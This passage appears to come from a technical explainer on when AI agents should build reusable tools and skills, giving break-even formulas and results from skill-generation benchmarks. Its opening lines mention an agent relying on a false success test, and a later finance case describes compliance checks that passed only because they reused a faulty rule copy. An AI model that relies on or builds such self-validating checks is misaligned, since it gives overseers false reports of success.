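TroVE's rule of deleting rarely used functions would have kept the false success test in SEAR, since the agent relied on it hundreds of times. A rule based on success rates would also have kept it if the agent had used that same test to judge success. TrackRL's method of withholding a skill could have exposed the problem, but only with an independent judge.

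## Deciding when a self-made tool is worth its cost

Making a reusable tool costs an agent money up front, because the agent has to write the code, test it and describe it well enough to find it in later tasks. Whether the tool saves more than it costs depends on how often the task recurs and what the agent would have done without it.

### The break-even number of uses

Suppose that making and testing a tool costs *F*, doing the task without it costs *a*, and doing the task with it costs *u*. The tool has paid for itself after

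*n* = *F* / (*a* − *u*)

uses. For `contributor_report`, the token counts and prices can stay the same as in the billing example, with two additions:

- To make and test the tool, the agent reads 40,000 tokens of traces, recorded responses and test results, and writes 6,000 tokens of code, tests and repairs. This costs 43¢.
- To use it, the agent reads the same 600 tokens of instructions and schemas plus 100 for the new tool's schema. It writes a 40-token call, gets back 240 tokens and writes a 200-token answer. This costs 1.37¢.

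| What the agent would do without the tool | Cost per report | Saving per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one call at a time | 29.36¢ | 27.99¢ | 2 |
| Make calls in batches | 17.02¢ | 15.65¢ | 3 |
| Write a throwaway program | 2.02¢ | 0.65¢ | 67 |

The tool makes up for the work of building it almost immediately when it replaces separate calls, but only after 67 reports when it replaces a throwaway program. The program already keeps the long lists of commits and issues out of the model's context, so the tool only saves the agent from writing the program again.

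The formula needs two more terms. If the tool works only a share *p* of the time, and the agent does the task the old way whenever it fails, the average saving falls from *a* − *u* to *p*·*a* − *u*. The agent also has to read the tool's description on tasks that don't use it. If there are *m* such tasks for every use, and each costs *s*, then

*n* = *F* / (*p*·*a* − *u* − *m*·*s*)

If the result is negative, the tool never pays for itself. Reading a 100-token schema costs about 0.06¢. If the tool works 90% of the time and there are two unrelated tasks per use, the break-even point rises from 3 uses to 4 when the alternative is batches, and from 67 to about 130 when the alternative is a program.

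The tool's saving over a program is so small that it disappears if the tool fails more than about a third of the time, or if there are more than ten unrelated tasks for each use. A separate search of the library that returns 500 tokens costs about half a cent. If the agent searched on every task, about three-quarters of its tasks would have to use the tool for it to save money overall.

Tokens may not be the main expense. Five minutes of human review at $60 an hour adds $5 to *F*. The tool then breaks even after 35 uses compared with batches and after more than 800 compared with a program. The team also has to pay part of *F* again whenever the code-hosting site changes its interface.

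The formula also assumes that the agent notices when the tool fails. Suppose a wrong report costs the team $5, and the tool makes one more unnoticed error per 100 uses than the alternative. Those extra errors cost an average of 5¢ per use, much more than the tool saves over a program.

### When agents write skills for themselves

A skill can also be worth making because it helps the agent succeed more often. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 realistic tasks, such as finding floods in river data or comparing investment funds' official filings. Each task comes with human-written skills and a program that checks the result. Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills in the `SKILL.md` format. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

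| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while skills from people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. The gap is probably larger in these tests than in ordinary work, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

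Each agent wrote its skills in one session and did the task in another. In the writing session, it could read the task and look around the sandbox, but it was told not to solve the task, so it never found out whether its skills worked.

One task was to work out the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The self-written skill stated that the scan was in millimeters and multiplied by 1,000 to convert. Both runs followed it and got the wrong answer, although everything else they did was right. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimeters. (Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimeter reading too.)

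But bad advice can't explain the whole loss. The researchers read twelve runs with large differences between conditions, and in ten of them the agent never looked at its skills. Another run, with Claude Code, ended while the agent was still writing the skill, even though it had already produced a correct solution.

An earlier version of the benchmark found a much smaller loss. Jiang and colleagues give its results as 1.3 points lower with self-written skills and 16.2 points higher with human-written ones. Several things changed between the versions:

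- The earlier version had 86 tasks in 11 subject areas, according to Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*. The current one has 87 tasks in 8 areas.
- The current results come from newer models.
- The original task format allowed only one continuous session. Li and colleagues developed a new format so that one session could write the skills and a fresh one could use them.

The procedure probably matters a lot, though nobody has tested these changes separately. In *SkillAlchemy*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the official skill-writing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI on the current 87 tasks. Without web access, the resulting skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.4 points on average. Skills written from a model's own knowledge probably don't help, and the size of the loss seems to depend on the setup.

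In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found a similar result in finance. They gave eight models 12 kinds of investment task, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a crash. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with skills the agent wrote, and 0.528 with skills people wrote.

The agent had 12 turns to write its skills, read them back and finish the task. Median token use rose from about 20,000 to 40,000 per task. Each skill was for a single task, so reuse could not offset the extra tokens. A smaller follow-up with four models, which also stopped cutting off long documents, found a gain of 0.039. Bek and colleagues point out that skills might do better if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks, but the researchers didn't try this.

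They also separated the human-written skills into documents and executable tools. Documents alone raised the score by 0.056 and tools alone by 0.195. The full package raised it by only 0.162, partly because the agent used up turns reading. In portfolio stress tests, the tools alone scored 0.469 and the full package 0.281. Documents did better at identifying types of risk, but some of that gain came from a list of the exact labels the scoring program expected.

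The researchers then had GPT-4.1 chain these tasks into one nine-stage process. None of the 33 resulting portfolios met the client's rules. In the first stage, the agent had written down the rules in the wrong form, so the software dropped several limits. The later compliance checks all passed because they relied on the same faulty copy. Errors like this are serious because no step in the process reveals them.

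### Two systems whose skills helped

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from machine-made skills on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks. The agent first attempts each task without skills. If it succeeds, it turns that run into a skill, then attempts the same task five more times. With GPT-5.5, its score on the 47 tasks for which it had a skill rose from 74.9% to 85.2%, higher than the 81.2% with human-written skills. Counting the other 28 tasks as zero, its score rose from 46.95% to 53.42%.

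The 28 tasks without a skill contributed nothing to the original 46.95% average either, so the agent was already failing them every time. The gain came from the agent's skills making it more reliable at tasks it could sometimes do. Human-written skills, by contrast, raised the score on those 28 tasks from zero to about 24%.

Testing a skill on the task it came from also favors details that won't apply elsewhere, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the skills contained file names or number ranges from the original run. One skill, for controlling a heating system, had worked once but was sensitive to measurement noise, and success on that task fell from 80% to 20%.

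The same study measured how many tokens the skills required. All three agents in the table used GPT-5.5, and the token counts are medians for the tasks on which each agent made a skill.

| Agent | Tokens to make a skill | Tokens per run without it | Tokens per run with it | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 364,000 | 579,000 | 499,000 | 5 |
| Claude Code | 557,000 | 503,000 | 352,000 | 4 |
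| Codex | 446,000 | 325,000 | 922,000 | Never |

Lin and colleagues report that a skill made by their agent needs about three runs to save as many tokens as it took to make. But they are comparing it with human-written skills, which used more tokens than working without skills. For an agent that starts without a skill, the figure is five runs. Codex's skills never save as many tokens as they took to make, though they cut the time per run by more than half. These figures exclude tasks on which an agent failed to make a skill.

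SkillAlchemy's gains are larger. Across four combinations of agent and model, it raised the average pass rate on all 87 tasks from 35.9% to 55.8%. Human-written skills did about equally well, at 54.4%. In the same tests, MUSE-Autoskill reached 47.2%.

SkillAlchemy starts from a short description of the task, but it can search documentation, code and other material on the web. It works in three steps:

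1. It looks for conditions that the description leaves out, by asking whether the procedure would change if one detail changed. For a request to plan a family trip, it might ask what would differ for someone traveling alone.
2. It collects the evidence for each instruction. An instruction becomes a general rule if a source says it applies broadly or if sources agree on it in different situations. If the evidence covers only one situation, the instruction becomes an example, and if sources conflict, SkillAlchemy leaves it out.
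3. It writes the remaining material as a skill folder.

Even without this method, the official tools from Anthropic and OpenAI went from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.5 once they could search the web. But SkillsBench and its human-written skills are public, so any maker with web access might come across the answers.

With Codex and GPT-5.5, SkillAlchemy's skills increased token use from 661,000 to 709,000 per run, but they also raised the success rate from 45.1% to 63.7%. Each success therefore took about 1.1 million tokens instead of 1.5 million. When a skill changes the success rate, *a* and *u* should be measured per success rather than per run.

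There is very little evidence that these skills help with a different task. Wang and colleagues reused skills made for exporting a 3D scene, without changing them, on two variations of that task. The agent succeeded in eight of ten runs with SkillAlchemy's skill, five with MUSE-Autoskill's, and seven with no skill.

### Web tools made by models and by people

Tools for websites provide a better test of reuse, because the agent makes them before it sees the test tasks. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of website tools. GPT-4o wrote the functions in the first, SkillWeaver's. WALT, a similar system, used GPT-5-mini to make a much smaller set, about eight tools per site. The third was the websites' official programming interfaces, written by people. The table shows how much each collection changed the success rate on WebArena, in percentage points.

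| Model using the tools | SkillWeaver, by GPT-4o | WALT, by GPT-5-mini | Official interfaces, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +13.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | +1.3 | −0.2 | +19.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −2.4 | +2.1 | +16.5 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | −0.7 | +4.9 | +14.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | +2.1 | +4.2 | +12.4 |

The human-made tools helped every model, but the machine-made tools mostly helped models weaker than the one that made them. When Lou and colleagues used SkillWeaver to have GPT-5 make tools for one site, GPT-5-nano's success rate on that site rose from 9.9% to 17.6%, while GPT-5's rose only from 43.4% to 44.5%. GPT-4o was an exception in SkillWeaver's original experiments, where its own tools raised its success rate by about seven points.

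The comparison with human-made tools is less clear than it looks in the table, because each collection of tools was used with a different basic agent. GPT-5 scored 49.9% with the official interfaces, but 52.9% in WALT's agent with no tools. The agent with the official interfaces started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.

The human-made tools also worked better in combination. Agents used two or more of them on 52% of the tasks and succeeded on 41% of those. With SkillWeaver, agents combined tools on 25% of the tasks and succeeded on 28% of those, and with WALT, on 18% and 32%. Tasks that need several tools are probably harder, which lowers all three success rates, but that doesn't explain why agents combined the human-made tools so much more often.

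Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' scope. Many of SkillWeaver's functions are meant to do a whole task, such as searching for products and marking them as on sale, and depend on the page being in a particular state. Agents never used many of them. The official interfaces mostly do small, predictable jobs and cover most of what users ask for. Lou and colleagues recommend making tools for fixed steps and leaving decisions to the agent.

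All three collections increased overall token use, especially the official interfaces, which gave the agent an average of 437 tools per site to choose from. Only WALT reduced the number of steps per task.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the maker had to go on | Where the researchers tested the skill | Change from no skills, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, SkillsBench | The task and its files, but no attempt at solving it | The same task | −8.1 to −11.5 |
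| Bek and colleagues, finance | The task, within the same 12 turns | The same task | +0.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, MUSE-Autoskill | A successful run | The same task, five more times | +6.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, SkillAlchemy | A short description and the web | The same task | +19.9 |
| Lou and colleagues, two sets of machine-made web tools | Earlier exploration of the site | Other tasks on the same site | −2.4 to +4.9 |

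A skill helps most clearly when it contains information that the model using it lacks. That information can come from a successful run, the web or a stronger model. A model that writes down its own guesses before trying the task adds no new information, and may then rely on those guesses too much.

Generated tests seem to matter less in these studies than good information. Lin and colleagues describe a system that tests its skills, but just 8% of its skill folders contained tests, and 90% contained only instructions. Most of its feedback came from the successful run.

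How often a skill is reused explains differences in cost better than differences in success rates. The finance agent used each skill once, so writing the skill could only raise the cost. SkillCraft's tasks repeat the same calls for several items, and most of the models it tested used far fewer tokens with saved skills.

Code works better than text in some cases and worse in others. In the finance study, tools helped much more than documents because most tasks needed exact calculations and people had tested the code. For web tasks, Lou and colleagues turned SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions. GPT-5 did better with these than with the functions or with nothing, probably because it could ignore the parts that didn't fit the page. GPT-5-nano did better with the functions. So a strong model may get more from instructions when the code is unreliable, while a weak one may need code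 it can run.

### Choosing between calls, a program and a tool

The choice between direct calls and a throwaway program can follow OpenAI's advice to use a program when the steps are predictable and code can shorten the results, and to use direct calls otherwise.

It makes sense to save a tool if all of the following are true:

- The task will come back with different inputs often enough to pass the break-even point before an interface changes.
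- The code has already worked on real data, and something other than the maker's own opinion confirms the result.
- The steps are the same each time. If some of them need judgment, the tool should leave those to the agent.
- Later agents will find the tool without an expensive search.

Making a tool is more worthwhile if a cheaper model will use it, because that model gains more from the maker's knowledge. There is no reason to make a tool if a good official one already does the job.

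Often nobody knows how many times a task will come back. A reasonable rule is to keep doing it the old way until the effort a tool would have saved equals the effort of making one, *F*, and then make it. If the task stops coming back before that point, the agent was right not to make the tool. If it continues, the agent has used *F* on missed savings and *F* on the tool, which is twice what it would have used by making the tool at the start. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after the choice between renting skis and buying them.

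For a team that wants one contributor report a month, a throwaway program is clearly better than a saved tool, because the team would need more than five years to reach 67 uses. A team that wants reports on 20 projects every month would reach 67 uses in the fourth month. If the tool fails one time in ten and there are two unrelated tasks for every use, the tool wouldn't become worthwhile until the seventh month. If the agent can't write programs and has to make its calls in batches, the tool is worth making even for four reports.
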